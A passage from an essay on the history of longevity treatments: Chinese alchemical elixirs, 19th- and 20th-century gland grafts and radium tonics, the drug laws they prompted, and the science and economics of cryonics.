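People who took elixirs may well have felt better at first. Needham and Lu Gwei-djen, a biochemist and historian, suggested in 1974 that many mineral preparations caused brief exhilaration, often with weight loss and increased sexual desire. This would explain why people kept taking elixirs and recommended them to friends. It does less to explain why Muzong started taking them after seeing his father's decline.

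When users felt ill, the manuals told them that the elixir was working. *The Record from the Stone Wall* matched symptoms to hidden illnesses that the elixir was supposedly driving out. For example, it said that a user who vomited mucus after fifteen days was getting rid of an illness between the spleen and the lungs. It also cited an ancient saying that a medicine cannot cure unless it causes dizziness. Some modern chemotherapy patients similarly assume that a treatment has to hurt to work. However, the manual advised cold porridge and cold washing for anyone still vomiting after eight days.

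Han Yu, who wrote the epitaph of his grandson-in-law after he died of elixir poisoning, called such explanations lamentable excuses. Liu adds that Han Yu himself took sulphur to invigorate his body, though *Lechery, substance abuse, and ... Han Yu?* notes that the main evidence for his use of mineral elixirs comes from a few literary works.

If an elixir failed, its maker could blame the preparation without questioning the theory of elixirs. In 506 Tao Hongjing opened his crucible and found a product the colour of frost. His disciples thought he had succeeded, but Tao insisted that a true elixir would shine in nine colours. He was using colour as a surrogate marker, with no evidence that a nine-coloured elixir would make anyone live longer. He blamed the failure on crowds of pilgrims who had polluted the mountain where he worked. A later official history attributed it to inferior ingredients,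 because a hostile northern state had cut off the supply of good ones.

Later alchemists gave more such explanations. A Tang treatise warned that mercury would stay poisonous unless the alchemist prepared it on odd-numbered days and at odd hours. Nobody could say that an elixir had failed while the client was alive. Waley points out in *Li Po and Alchemy* that if the client died, the alchemist could blame the client for having spoiled the effect through sexual or other physical exertion.

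Daoists could see even a client's death as a success, because they believed in "corpse deliverance", in which a master seemed to die but had left his body behind as a cicada leaves its shell. In a well-known legend, the alchemist Wei Boyang fed a new elixir to a dog, which died. He and one disciple took it anyway and died too. Two other disciples fled and only later learned that Wei, the loyal disciple and the dog had all become immortal. In 472 a general named Sun Liang took an elixir despite his alchemist's warning that it was still poisonous, felt a piercing pain in his heart and died. People later reported seeing him riding west on a white horse.

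Needham and Lu thought poisoning might have supplied physical evidence for such stories. Mercury and arsenic can slow the decay of a corpse, and a well-preserved corpse looked like proof that the elixir had worked. They also suggested that some users woke from comas and seemed to have returned from death. Both ideas are plausible, but they better explain how an existing belief could have gained support than why people came to hold it.

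Believers expected users of a successful elixir to fall ill and apparently die, so they did not count illness or death as evidence that an elixir had failed. The scholar Shen Kuo, writing in 1088, went further and used a death to argue that people should not rule out an elixir of immortality. A student of his cousin had eaten a leftover piece of an elixir made from cinnabar, become delirious and died the next day. Shen believed that raw cinnabar was safe even for a newborn baby. If heat could turn something so harmless into a deadly poison, he argued, some other process might turn it into something just as beneficial. He still urged people to be very careful.

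### Showmanship and supply

Alchemists also competed for imperial patronage, and an ordinary elixir no longer attracted much attention. In 744 Sun Taichong announced that he could produce an elixir that made itself. The chief minister and a representative of the emperor went to investigate. They put water in a stove and charcoal beside it, sealed the stove and left. Several months later they found the seals intact, the charcoal burned to ash and a glowing elixir inside. Waley thinks Sun had discovered a phosphorescent substance and a way to replace seals without leaving a trace.

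The investigators had taken precautions against fraud, but they checked only whether the elixir had made itself. What mattered to the emperor was whether it would keep him alive. The emperor swallowed it, gave Sun a paid post with no duties in the Department of Waterways, and lived to 77. His survival shows only that the pill was fairly harmless, but it must have looked like a success to anyone at court who already believed in elixirs.

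The growth of the elixir market depended on supply as well as salesmanship. In Tao's time realgar cost as much as gold, but after the Sui and Tang dynasties reunited China, it became almost worthless in the region that produced it. Aristocrats and scholars could now afford elixirs, which had been a luxury for emperors. Fear of death presumably had not increased much, so it cannot explain the market's growth on its own. But this growth is only weak evidence that sellers created the demand, since people who already wanted an elixir would also have bought more at a lower price.

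### Accident or suicide

Needham treated most of these deaths as accidents. In 1979 Michel Strickmann, a scholar of Daoism, objected that Daoist writers had described the deadly effects of many elixirs in detail and even with rapture, so an adept who took one would have known it was lethal. Strickmann concluded that some of the deaths were ritual suicides by people who expected to become immortal by dying. His best example is Tao's disciple Zhou Ziliang, who had visions of divine beings telling him to take a poisonous elixir and did so in 516, at about twenty.

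The case of Zhou is persuasive, but one reviewer of Strickmann's work went much further and thought it almost ludicrous to suppose that any Daoist, emperor or commoner, had died from an elixir by accident. But Tang alchemists worked hard to keep their customers alive. One treatise warned that a dose of about 0.2 grams was extremely dangerous and could make a person "die temporarily" for half a day, and it recommended one sixty-fourth of that amount. Muzong would also have had little reason to execute his father's alchemists if he had thought elixirs were meant to kill.

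Strickmann's explanation therefore works best for devout adepts such as Zhou. For emperors, accidental poisoning is much more likely, because their alchemists assured them that they had removed the danger. According to Liu and Kuriyama, each new generation of alchemists claimed to have succeeded where the last had failed.

### Early attempts at control

Emperor Daowu of the Northern Wei dynasty, who died in 409, set up an office to make elixirs and forced prisoners sentenced to death to test them. Many of the prisoners died, and Daowu never took an elixir himself.

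Testing elixirs on prisoners was brutal, but it was a reasonable test of safety, even with few prisoners. If an elixir kills three people in ten, the chance that ten prisoners will all survive it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The test could not show whether an elixir prolonged life. The official history records the results as inconclusive, which is odd after so many deaths unless the court still hoped for a better batch.

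Emperor Wenxuan of the Northern Qi dynasty, who reigned from 550 to 559, took a less cruel precaution. He had an alchemist make him a famous elixir, put it in a jade box and said, "I will wait until I am about to die to take it." By the reasoning in the previous section, he would have almost nothing to lose by taking it on his deathbed. But the reason he gave was that he still enjoyed the pleasures of the world and was not ready to fly to heaven. He may have meant this, or it may have been a polite excuse to avoid swallowing mercury. Emperors also often died suddenly, in which case the plan would have failed.

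In 819 an official submitted a memorial, a written appeal to the emperor, that tried to dissuade Xianzong from taking elixirs. He argued that real immortals would be hiding in the mountains rather than advertising at court. He added that medicines were for curing illness and should not be taken constantly like food, least of all metals and minerals full of "burning poison". Citing an ancient rule that a minister should taste the prince's medicine before the prince did, he asked that everyone who made or recommended an elixir be required to take it for a year first.

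Xianzong rejected the proposal, which would have put the risk on the people who profited from the sale. A conscious fraud would probably have left court. The test would have been less effective against sincere alchemists, some of whom did take their own elixirs and died. A year was also too short to reveal slow poisoning. Ye Mengde's friend took his elixir for three years before the ulcers appeared. Even so, the test would probably have exposed the most toxic products, and it required no theory of how they worked.

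The court usually tried to control alchemists by punishing them after the emperor had died. When Xianzong died, it had Liu Mi flogged and executed. This did little to deter others, because a successful alchemist could expect rank and money while his patron lived, and Liu himself had become a governor. Punishing the alchemist also made it easy to blame him instead of the theory behind the elixirs, so Muzong could think that his father had hired the wrong man.

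People slowly moved to safer methods. Needham notes that Daoists had always had alternatives to mineral elixirs, including diet, breathing exercises, gymnastics and meditation. After the tenth century, their dominant practice became "inner alchemy", in which adepts meditated and cultivated the body's energies. Liu thinks poisoning probably contributed to this change. By the end of the Yuan dynasty in 1368, the more cautious remaining alchemists had generally replaced metals with plant and animal ingredients.

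These methods were generally far less dangerous, but nobody had shown that they lengthened life either. The palace also continued to use the older elixirs. Historians suspect that they contributed to the deaths of the Jiajing Emperor in 1567 and the Yongzheng Emperor in 1735, the latter more than nine hundred years after the official's proposal to Xianzong.

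## Gland treatments and radium tonics, 1889 to 1938

Between 1889 and 1938, people in Europe and North America bought gland extracts, gland grafts and radioactive water, hoping to recover their youth. Like the Chinese alchemists, the sellers had a theory of why bodies fail, but theirs drew on new discoveries about hormones and radioactivity. Some of that science was sound, which made the products harder to dismiss.

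### Brown-Séquard's injections

On 1 June 1889 Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, a distinguished physiologist aged 72, told the Society of Biology in Paris that he had injected himself with an extract of animal testicles and regained the vigour he had had several years earlier. He had noticed that men castrated in childhood were weak, and concluded that the testicles supply something that keeps the body strong. He thought old men were running short of it. To replace it, he crushed the testicle of a dog or guinea pig, added a little distilled water, filtered the mixture and injected about one cubic centimetre under his skin.

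A Buffalo medical journal printed a translated account of Brown-Séquard's results in *The Brown-Sequard Fluide Testiculaire* (1889). Before the injections, he could stand at his laboratory work for only half an hour a day. The day after the second injection, he stood for more than three hours. His measured arm strength increased, his bowels worked better and he found intellectual work easier. Five of the first eight injections also caused intense pain lasting five to fifteen hours. He acknowledged that readers might attribute the benefits to his imagination, and asked other physiologists to repeat the experiment.

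Brown-Séquard also compared testicular extracts with water. Three men aged 54, 56 and 68 improved after receiving the extracts, while two others who received water did not. The comparison was a good idea, but five people were far too few. If three of the five were going to feel better anyway, there was a one in ten chance that they would be the three who had received the extracts. Brown-Séquard also hoped the extracts would work, which could have influenced his judgment of the results.

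Cussons, Walsh and colleagues (2002), in *Brown-Séquard revisited*, followed Brown-Séquard's recipe using testicles that vets had removed from five dogs. One injection of the extract contained on average 112 billionths of a gram of testosterone, the main male hormone. A healthy man secretes about six milligrams a day, so Brown-Séquard would have needed about 54 litres of extract a day to match that. The extract contained so little because testicles release testosterone as they make it, storing very little, and the hormone barely dissolves in water. The researchers concluded that he had experienced a placebo effect, an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to work. They are very probably right, although they did not measure every hormone in the extract.

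Many American doctors began offering the injections before anyone had repeated the experiment. The editorial *The Brown-Séquard “Elixir”* complained in October 1889 that doctors who knew little about preventing infection had rushed to offer them, often because patients urged them to. Some patients developed blood poisoning from decaying matter in the syringes. The editorial blamed incompetent doctors for discrediting what it still called a real scientific discovery. Chinese alchemists had similarly defended their elixirs by blaming bad preparation rather than the theory.

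Four years later the Buffalo doctor William Krauss, in *What the Newer Therapeutic Procedures Have Done for Neurology*, compared the method to a rocket that bursts brilliantly and falls to the ground. But the extracts kept selling after the method lost its scientific reputation. Cussons and colleagues note that doctors went on using testicular extracts for several decades, and that extracts of spleen, liver and spinal cord also became fashionable.

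One of these extracts did work. In 1891 the English doctor George Murray injected sheep thyroid into a woman whose thyroid had failed, and she recovered. The thyroid, unlike the testicle, stores a large supply of its hormone, so a crude extract can contain a useful dose. Murray was also treating a specific deficiency with visible symptoms, so success was much easier to recognise than in someone who was merely ageing. After his success, a reasonable person in the 1890s could have expected other glands to yield cures too.

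### Steinach's operation and Voronoff's grafts

In Vienna, the physiologist Eugen Steinach proposed an operation to make the body produce more hormone itself, instead of relying on injections that wore off. The surgeon would tie or cut the duct that carries sperm out of the testicle. Steinach thought the sperm-making tissue would then shrink and leave room for the hormone-making cells to multiply.

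A contemporary magazine's *Reviews of Books* described a volume by Paul Kammerer, Steinach's assistant and "ardent admirer". Kammerer claimed that tying ducts, transplanting glands and exposing people to X-rays could all rejuvenate them, and that women could benefit as well as men. An earlier German version had shown pictures of animal experiments, while the new one had photographs of supposedly rejuvenated patients. Such photographs are better for selling a treatment but are weaker evidence, since a patient can look younger after a rest, a shave or a change of lighting.

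Famous patients gave conflicting reports. According to *The Scientific and Cultural Journey to Ovarian Rejuvenation*, the poet W. B. Yeats had the operation at 69 and praised it for restoring his energy and sexual drive, but Sigmund Freud, who had it at 67 while suffering from oral cancer, found that it did nothing for his productivity. Yeats wrote some of his most admired poems after the operation, but he had been writing great poems for decades, so the late ones are weak evidence that it helped him.

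The operation was essentially a vasectomy. Millions of men have since had vasectomies for contraception, and doctors have found no sign that the procedure makes them younger.

Serge Voronoff, a Russian-born surgeon in Paris, transplanted the glands themselves. *The Grafting of Glands* (1919), in the British journal *The Hospital*, reported that he had performed about 120 testicular grafts on goats to test whether a transplanted testicle could keep secreting hormones. He used a whole testicle in 25 of them and a piece in the rest. The journal respected this work but condemned newspapers for presenting it as a way to prolong human life. Voronoff soon began grafting slices of chimpanzee or baboon testicle into men.

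This was plausible at the time because the sex glands do release hormones into the blood, and surgeons did not yet understand how thoroughly the immune system destroys tissue from another species. Frank Lydston, a Chicago doctor, had already implanted in his own scrotum a testicle from an 18-year-old who had died by suicide. He hoped such implants might delay ageing and prolong life, and he published *Experimental Implantation of the Generative Glands* (1914) at once to establish that he had been first.

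In a proper trial of the grafts, the comparison group would have had a sham operation, and neither the men nor their examiners would have known who had received a gland. Voronoff and Steinach's followers relied largely on case reports. Their patients had chosen, paid for and endured the surgery, so they had strong reasons to want to feel better.

Opinion turned slowly against gland grafts as the study of hormones became a laboratory science. In 1935 chemists isolated testosterone and learned to make it, so doctors could give a known dose instead of grafting monkey glands. But some doctors still believed in grafts. *A proposed cure for homosexuality and the circulation of male hormone therapies* (Lima, 2025) describes a Brazilian medical examiner who was still praising Voronoff's work in 1938, while admitting that some grafts had failed.

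Testosterone is now a standard treatment for men whose bodies make too little of it, but it has not proved to be a cure for ageing. Cussons and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2002 and found that randomised trials in healthy elderly men had shown no convincing benefit for muscle strength, well-being or sexual function. They worried that doctors were once again mistaking a placebo effect for a real benefit.

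### John Brinkley's goat glands

John Brinkley turned gland grafting into a mass-market business. From 1917 he transplanted goat testicles into men in Milford, Kansas, promising to restore their virility. According to Judge Foster's opinion in *Brinkley v. Fishbein* (1940), Brinkley later admitted in court that his medical degree came from a diploma mill, that he had treated between 5,000 and 6,000 people, and that he charged up to $750 for the operation. His gross income was about $100,000 a month.

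Radio brought in many of the customers. Brinkley's station, KFKB, mixed entertainment with the "medical question box", a half-hour programme he presented three times a day. Listeners wrote in with their symptoms, and Brinkley diagnosed them on air without having met them and told them which of his numbered remedies to buy from pharmacists who paid him a share. Judge Robb (1931), in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission*, examined the broadcast for 1 April 1930, in which Brinkley prescribed for 44 people and sent 34 of them to buy his own products. Over three months, 91% of the station's income came from his hospital and his network of pharmacists.

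The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the station's licence in June 1930. It held that Brinkley endangered the public by prescribing for patients he had not seen, and that he ran the station for his own benefit. According to a report in the court file, D.C. Circuit (1930), a minority of the commissioners would have given him a probationary licence if he stopped prescribing on air. Brinkley argued that the refusal was censorship. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the commission had not vetted any programme in advance and was entitled to judge a station by its record. The court had allowed KFKB to keep broadcasting during the appeal, so Brinkley gained several more months of advertising.

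The Kansas medical board revoked Brinkley's licence in September 1930. Three days later, HistoryNet reports, he announced that he was running for governor, the office that appointed the board. It was too late to put his name on the ballot, so his supporters had to write it in. He still won nearly 30% of the vote, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *John R. Brinkley*. Many Kansans evidently saw him as the victim of a jealous medical profession, and he had been broadcasting to them by radio for years.

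He then moved beyond the reach of both regulators. The American broadcasters' association reported that he would soon open a station at Villa Acuña in Mexico, across the river from Del Rio, Texas (NAB, 1931). It was to broadcast at 75 kilowatts, compared with KFKB's five. Mexican authorities closed the new station in 1933, and in 1934 the US Congress banned American studios from sending programmes by telephone line to transmitters in Mexico. Neither action kept him off the air for long, and in 1938 he was still advertising from Villa Acuña.

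In Texas, Brinkley switched from goat glands to prostate operations and injections. According to Time's *Medicine*, an account of the libel trial in 1939, chemists at the American Medical Association found that his leading rejuvenation drug contained water, blue dye and a little hydrochloric acid. He often charged $250 for a course of it. By his own figures, he made $1.1 million in 1937, seven years after losing both licences. The following year, a competitor in Del Rio began offering the same operation for less, and Brinkley moved his practice to Arkansas. A cheaper rival could draw away his customers because they had no way of telling whose operation was better.

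Brinkley made a mistake by suing Morris Fishbein for libel. Fishbein, a doctor who edited the American Medical Association's magazine *Hygeia*, had called him a quack and a charlatan in print, and Brinkley demanded $250,000. Truth was a defence to libel in Texas, so Fishbein's lawyers could question Brinkley on the witness stand about his degree, his methods and his income. The jury found for Fishbein. In March 1940 the appeal court upheld the verdict and agreed that Brinkley's conduct justified calling him a quack.

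After the verdict, former patients and others brought a series of claims against Brinkley, and he declared bankruptcy in January 1941. Time had reported that nobody expected the verdict to damage his business. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Richard Brinkley (1885–1942)* says that a federal grand jury indicted him for mail fraud that September. He died in May 1942, before the trial.

The lawsuit succeeded where two regulators had failed, probably in part because a licence is valid only where it was issued. Someone who loses one can move, but creditors can pursue a debtor from state to state. Unhappy customers and their lawyers also learned from the verdict that a jury was willing to believe the worst about Brinkley. But the verdict came 22 years after the first goat-gland operation, and only because he had brought the case himself.

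### Radithor

In 1923 Brinkley signed an agreement with William Bailey, a New York businessman, to combine goat glands with radium. Nothing seems to have come of it, but Bailey went on to sell Radithor, the most notorious tonic of the period. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)* describes it as distilled water containing at least one microcurie each of two forms of radium. A microcurie is a unit of radioactivity, roughly the amount given off by one millionth of a gram of ordinary radium. Bailey sold more than 400,000 bottles at a dollar each.

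He was not a doctor, although newspapers called him one, and a Chicago court had fined him in 1918 over a supposed cure for impotence. His booklets claimed that Radithor stimulated the hormone glands and relieved well over a hundred conditions, including "senility", "sexual decline" and "wrinkles". They also claimed that it was safe because alpha radiation, one of several kinds that radium gives off, supplied most of the energy but could not penetrate far and so did no damage.

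That argument is half true. Alpha particles from a source outside the body stop in the dead outer layer of the skin. But radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds some swallowed radium into bone. There the particles' short range makes them more dangerous, because they deliver all their energy to nearby living cells. Doctors had reason to know this by 1928, because young women in New Jersey who painted watch dials with radium had already begun to die.

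Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh industrialist and former amateur golf champion, started drinking the radium tonic Radithor in December 1927. His doctor, Charles Moyar, had recommended it after Byers hurt his arm following a football game. Byers was also rumoured to want to improve his sex life. He drank about three bottles a day for two years, felt invigorated, and gave cases to his friends and some to his horses. In 1930 his teeth began to fall out. He stopped drinking it, but surgeons eventually had to remove most of his jaw. He died on 31 March 1932, aged 51.

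Time reported that the autopsy found 36 micrograms of radium in Byers's bones. Ten micrograms was thought to be fatal. At three bottles a day, he would have drunk about 2,200 bottles and swallowed at least 2,200 micrograms, so less than 2% of the radium had stayed in his body. If he retained the same share throughout, he reached the fatal amount after about 600 bottles, or seven months. The pains in his jaw began roughly two years after that. This rough estimate suggests that quitting when the pains first gave him a reason to could not have saved him.

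Most of Bailey's customers must have drunk far less than Byers, since 400,000 bottles would have supplied only about 180 people at his rate. Wealthy customers were at greater risk because they could afford to drink more. Buying a genuine product also raised the risk. Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle held less radium than he promised, and nobody did. Many competing devices barely made water radioactive, so their customers were safer.

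Moyar said that he had drunk as much radium water as Byers and was healthy at 51, and he blamed Byers's death on blood diseases and gout. An official at the Tang court had once proposed that anyone who recommended an elixir should have to take it for a year first. Moyar would apparently have passed that test, but one healthy survivor proves little when a poison acts slowly and affects people differently. Mayor Walker of New York, who used a device that added a short-lived radioactive gas to his drinking water, told reporters after Byers's death that he would not give it up.

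Byers took Radithor for a sore arm because a doctor he trusted suggested it, and he continued because he felt well. He had a great deal to lose, and his case does not fit the usual picture of a desperate patient.

### What regulators could do about it

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required labels to be truthful. Congress amended it in 1912 to also prohibit false claims of cures, but only in a medicine's labelling (Agres, *100 Years*). Bailey kept his claims off the packaging, so the FDA could not stop him (Daugherty, History.com). Because the law did not require medicines to be safe, it banned plain water labelled as radium water but allowed water that contained the radium.

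The FTC could act against Bailey's advertising, and had issued a complaint on 5 February 1930 (reproduced in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*). According to the complaint, Bailey had done no research, his "laboratory" was where he diluted radioactive fluid with distilled water, and he had published his own books under other people's names. In September 1931 an FTC lawyer interviewed Byers, whose head was in bandages and who could hardly speak. Bailey stopped contesting the case that month, and the commission issued its order on 19 December.

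The order only required Bailey to stop claiming that Radithor was harmless or relieved any of the listed conditions, and to stop calling his premises a laboratory. It did not ban the sale of radium water, and it came 22 months after the complaint, apparently after his company had closed. Bailey went on to run three more companies that sold radioactive products, and later blamed the Depression for their failure.

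FDA officials had wanted a stronger law for years. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) describes how they hired Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter, to explain the weaknesses of the 1906 act to the public. The agency put together an exhibit of harmful and worthless products, which a reporter called the "American Chamber of Horrors". By 1937 politicians had settled most of their disagreements about a replacement law, but the bill had stalled.

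A mass poisoning unrelated to ageing treatments prompted Congress to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. The previous year, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee had made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but never tested whether it was poisonous. The mixture caused kidney failure and killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

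Massengill had broken no law by selling a poison. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had labeled it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, and it contained none. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had distributed. If the recovered medicine had killed people at the same rate as the rest, about 4,000 more would have died.

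President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had cited radium poisoning among other harms when he argued for the law, so Radithor contributed a little to the case for reform. But the bill was before Congress for five years despite such cases, and it passed only after children had died.

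The new rule would probably have kept Radithor off the market, given what doctors knew by then about the dial painters. It would have done much less to stop Brinkley's blue water or a sterile version of Brown-Séquard's extract, since both were fairly harmless. Congress did not require companies to prove that a drug worked until the Drug Amendments of 1962, which it passed after another safety scandal, in which thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. Products that are merely useless rarely cause scandals, because their customers die at about the same age as they would have without them. Neither law required proof before a surgeon could offer an operation, so state medical boards would still have been responsible for regulating goat-gland grafts.

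## Cryonics

The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 protect living patients, but cryonics customers are legally dead before their treatment begins, so the procedure cannot shorten their lives. In the inequality p × G > q × L, the time left to lose (L) is therefore zero, and any chance of revival would make the gamble worthwhile if money did not matter. Robert Ettinger, a physicist and science-fiction writer, launched the idea in 1962 and expected a mass movement, but the main American and European providers now have about 4,000 living members.

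### From legal death to storage

In the best case, a team is waiting at the bedside when a doctor pronounces death. According to *Rest in Freeze* (Mohammed, 2024), the team restarts the circulation mechanically, gives drugs to protect the tissue and cools the body to between 10°C and 0°C, which slows the breakdown of cells. It then washes out the blood and replaces much of the body's water with a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. Finally, it cools the body to about −120°C and then to −196°C for storage in liquid nitrogen. Members can save money by storing only the head. The storage flasks need no electricity, but staff must top up the nitrogen as it boils away.

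The cryoprotectant is meant to prevent ice, which draws water out of cells and tears the connections between neurons. If the solution is concentrated enough, it thickens as it cools and sets like glass without forming crystals, a process called vitrification. But cryoprotectants are toxic at high concentrations. Large organs need more concentrated, and therefore more toxic, solutions because they cool slowly, which gives crystals more time to form.

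Vitrified tissue can also crack at very low temperatures. The Cryonics Society, which promotes cryonics, reported that in August 2026 a Swiss foundation received the first human-sized unit for storing bodies at a slightly warmer temperature, which is meant to reduce cracking.

### From embryos to whole brains

Fertility clinics routinely vitrify human embryos that later become healthy children. Small pieces of brain tissue can also survive vitrification. In 2026, *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reported that, after rewarming, tiny lab-grown clumps of human brain cells showed electrical activity similar to that of untreated clumps.

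The best evidence on adult brain tissue comes from mice. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cut slices about a third of a millimetre thick from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They vitrified the slices, kept them for up to a week and rewarmed them. The neurons fired again, and their connections could still grow stronger with use, which is thought to be how the brain learns.

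The same experiments show that the safe range of cryoprotectant concentrations is narrow. With a 59% cryoprotectant solution, the slices used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue. A 65% solution prevented ice even during slow rewarming, but oxygen use fell by more than half.

German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains, but only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. The brains lost about 30% of their normal weight through dehydration. The researchers then sliced the brains to test the hippocampus, so they did not revive a mouse or a whole working brain. A human brain is more than ten times as wide as a mouse's, and the time heat takes to escape grows with the square of the width, so the centre of a human brain would take over a hundred times as long to cool.

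Researchers have vitrified and rewarmed rat hearts, livers and kidneys. Larger organs are harder to preserve this way. Alcor in Arizona, the oldest of the large cryonics providers, has experimented on pig kidneys. According to an Alcor newsletter quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, about 40% of the kidneys vitrified well, and the rest formed small ice crystals deep inside.

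Nobody has restored function to a whole human brain after storage. Fortune (2024) mentions an experiment in which scientists recovered a rabbit brain in near-perfect condition, but they had first treated it with a chemical fixative, which preserves structure but kills the cells. In 2026 the cryobiologist Greg Fahy described the stored brain of his friend Stephen Coles, who died of cancer in 2014, as "astonishingly well preserved". According to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, John Bischof, who studies organ preservation at the University of Minnesota, replied that the brain was not alive. Both statements can be true because Fahy was describing the brain's structure, not whether it could function.

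### Could future doctors repair the damage?

Proponents' best argument is that structure is what matters. During some heart operations, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain shows no electrical activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, note that patients routinely recover fully after 30 minutes of this. Their memories must therefore lie in something that lasts when activity stops, presumably the physical connections between neurons. If cryonics preserves those connections, future doctors might repair damage that is fatal today. (Some companies sell brain preservation in the hope of copying the brain into a computer instead.)

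The dispute over cryonics is largely about whether the damage to a stored brain leaves enough information to reconstruct its original structure.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 334 American doctors to imagine a patient preserved within minutes, whose brain was intact down to the connections between cells. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough information remained to make revival possible one day. When the same team surveyed neuroscientists, the median was 40%. These are guesses about an ideal case. One of the three researchers, Emil Kendziorra, also runs the cryonics company Tomorrow Biostasis. When asked simply whether preservation could allow revival, 28% of the doctors found it plausible and 47% found it implausible.

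Many scientists who work with low temperatures are more sceptical. The Society for Cryobiology, their professional body, passed a resolution rejecting cryonics. German and colleagues say their results have limited implications for cryonics because their experiments did not include the damage around the time of death. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who studies bioethics, said in Michigan Public's *What science says about Michigan labs plan to bring frozen bodies back* (2016) that he would take cryonicists much more seriously if they could revive a mouse.

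The argument from structure is difficult to refute, because proponents can claim that a more advanced technology could repair almost any damage. Chinese alchemists had a similar defence when they treated a client's death as a step towards immortality. However, cryonics researchers can test parts of their claim, and the mouse slices passed a test that earlier attempts had failed. That result makes future revival somewhat more plausible, but it is weak evidence that someone could be revived after dying in hospital and being cooled only hours later.

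### Chatsworth

Robert Nelson, a Los Angeles television repairman, led the Cryonics Society of California. In January 1967 he and his associates froze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor who had died of cancer. Bedford was the first person to enter long-term storage. His family took charge of his body, and in 1987 his son transferred it to Alcor, where it remains.

After Bedford, Nelson froze several people who had left little or no money, and he relied on their relatives to pay for storage as the bills came in. When payments stopped, he tried to save money by opening one capsule and packing three more bodies in with the man already there. He kept the capsules in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, on the edge of Los Angeles. They needed regular nitrogen deliveries and frequent repairs, which Nelson could not keep up with, and the bodies thawed during the 1970s.

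The failure became public in 1979. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) reports nine abandoned and decomposed bodies in the vault. Relatives sued Nelson and Joseph Klockgether, the mortician who had worked with him. They said Nelson had let them go on believing the bodies were frozen. In 1981 a jury awarded the relatives hundreds of thousands of dollars.

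Nelson's conduct made things worse, but an honest manager would probably have failed eventually too. If each family had a 5% chance every year of ceasing to pay, because of a death, a divorce or a lost job, about 60% would still be paying after ten years and 8% after fifty. The Cryonics Society of New York had also collapsed, in 1974. The customer was dead and could not complain, and relatives who visited could not see inside a sealed capsule.

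### Insurance and patient trusts

Alcor and other surviving providers now generally require customers to arrange full payment in advance. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* explains that one sum, the "funding minimum", covers both the procedure and later storage. About 90% of Alcor's members fund it with life insurance that names Alcor as the beneficiary, according to Mohammed. A healthy young person can thus cover a $200,000 bill through affordable monthly premiums.

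Funding cryonics through life insurance works badly for someone who is already dying, because insurers will rarely sell them a policy. Inflation also reduces the value of a fixed payout. If someone buys a $200,000 policy at 40 and dies at 85, the payout will be worth about $53,000 in today's money, assuming 3% annual inflation. Alcor therefore recommends policies whose payout grows over time.

Alcor places part of each payment in trusts that are separate from its operating budget. Alcor says that it intends to pay for storage solely from the trusts' income, so that the money never runs out. Let P be the sum set aside for one person, r the annual return after inflation and fees, and C the annual cost of storage. The money lasts forever if

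P × r ≥ C

Alcor has allocated about $110,000 of a $200,000 fee to storage. At a 2% return, that provides $2,200 a year. Under two hypothetical storage costs, the fund would keep growing at $2,000 a year but run out after about 67 years at $3,000. A 3% return would provide $3,300 a year, enough to cover the $3,000 cost indefinitely. But if wages and nitrogen prices rise 1% a year faster than other prices, a 3% return will cover only as much storage as a 2% return otherwise would. A trust can therefore pay for storage indefinitely on reasonable assumptions, but with little room for error.

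Michael Perry, Alcor's historian, published a model of these costs in 1990, and *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* updates it. Perry died in April 2026 after a vehicle struck him, and the trusts now pay to store his brain.

Money in a trust is useful only while an organisation exists to spend it properly. Stodolsky (2016) points out in *The growth and decline of cryonics* that about 30% of small businesses disappear within five years. If that rate continued for a century, fewer than one in a thousand would survive. This estimate is too pessimistic, because most failures happen early and Alcor has lasted since 1972. With a 0.5% risk of failure each year, an organisation would have a 37% chance of surviving 200 years.

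Stodolsky's best comparison is with chantries, medieval English funds that paid priests to say Masses for the dead in perpetuity. The first dated from the 1180s, and the Crown suppressed most of them in 1547, which sound investment would not have prevented.

Stodolsky considers about half of prearranged cases poor because cooling began late. Multiplying the doctors' 25.5% by a 50% chance of prompt cooling and a 37% chance that the organisation survives gives a rough estimate of just under 5% for a member's chances. This estimate excludes the chance that anyone invents the technology and chooses to use it, and the doctors assumed a better-preserved brain than any provider can promise.

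### Sixty years of low enrolment

The comparison website CryoComparisons listed 1,442 living members and 248 people in storage at Alcor in February 2025. It listed more than 750 members and 20 people in storage at Tomorrow Biostasis in Berlin in March 2024. The Cryonics Institute (2024), which Ettinger founded in Michigan, reported 2,255 members and 264 human patients in December 2024. Wikiwand's *Cryonics Institute* gives a later figure of 2,322 members, 278 of them in storage. Together these three providers have about 4,200 living members and 550 people in storage, not counting KrioRus in Russia.

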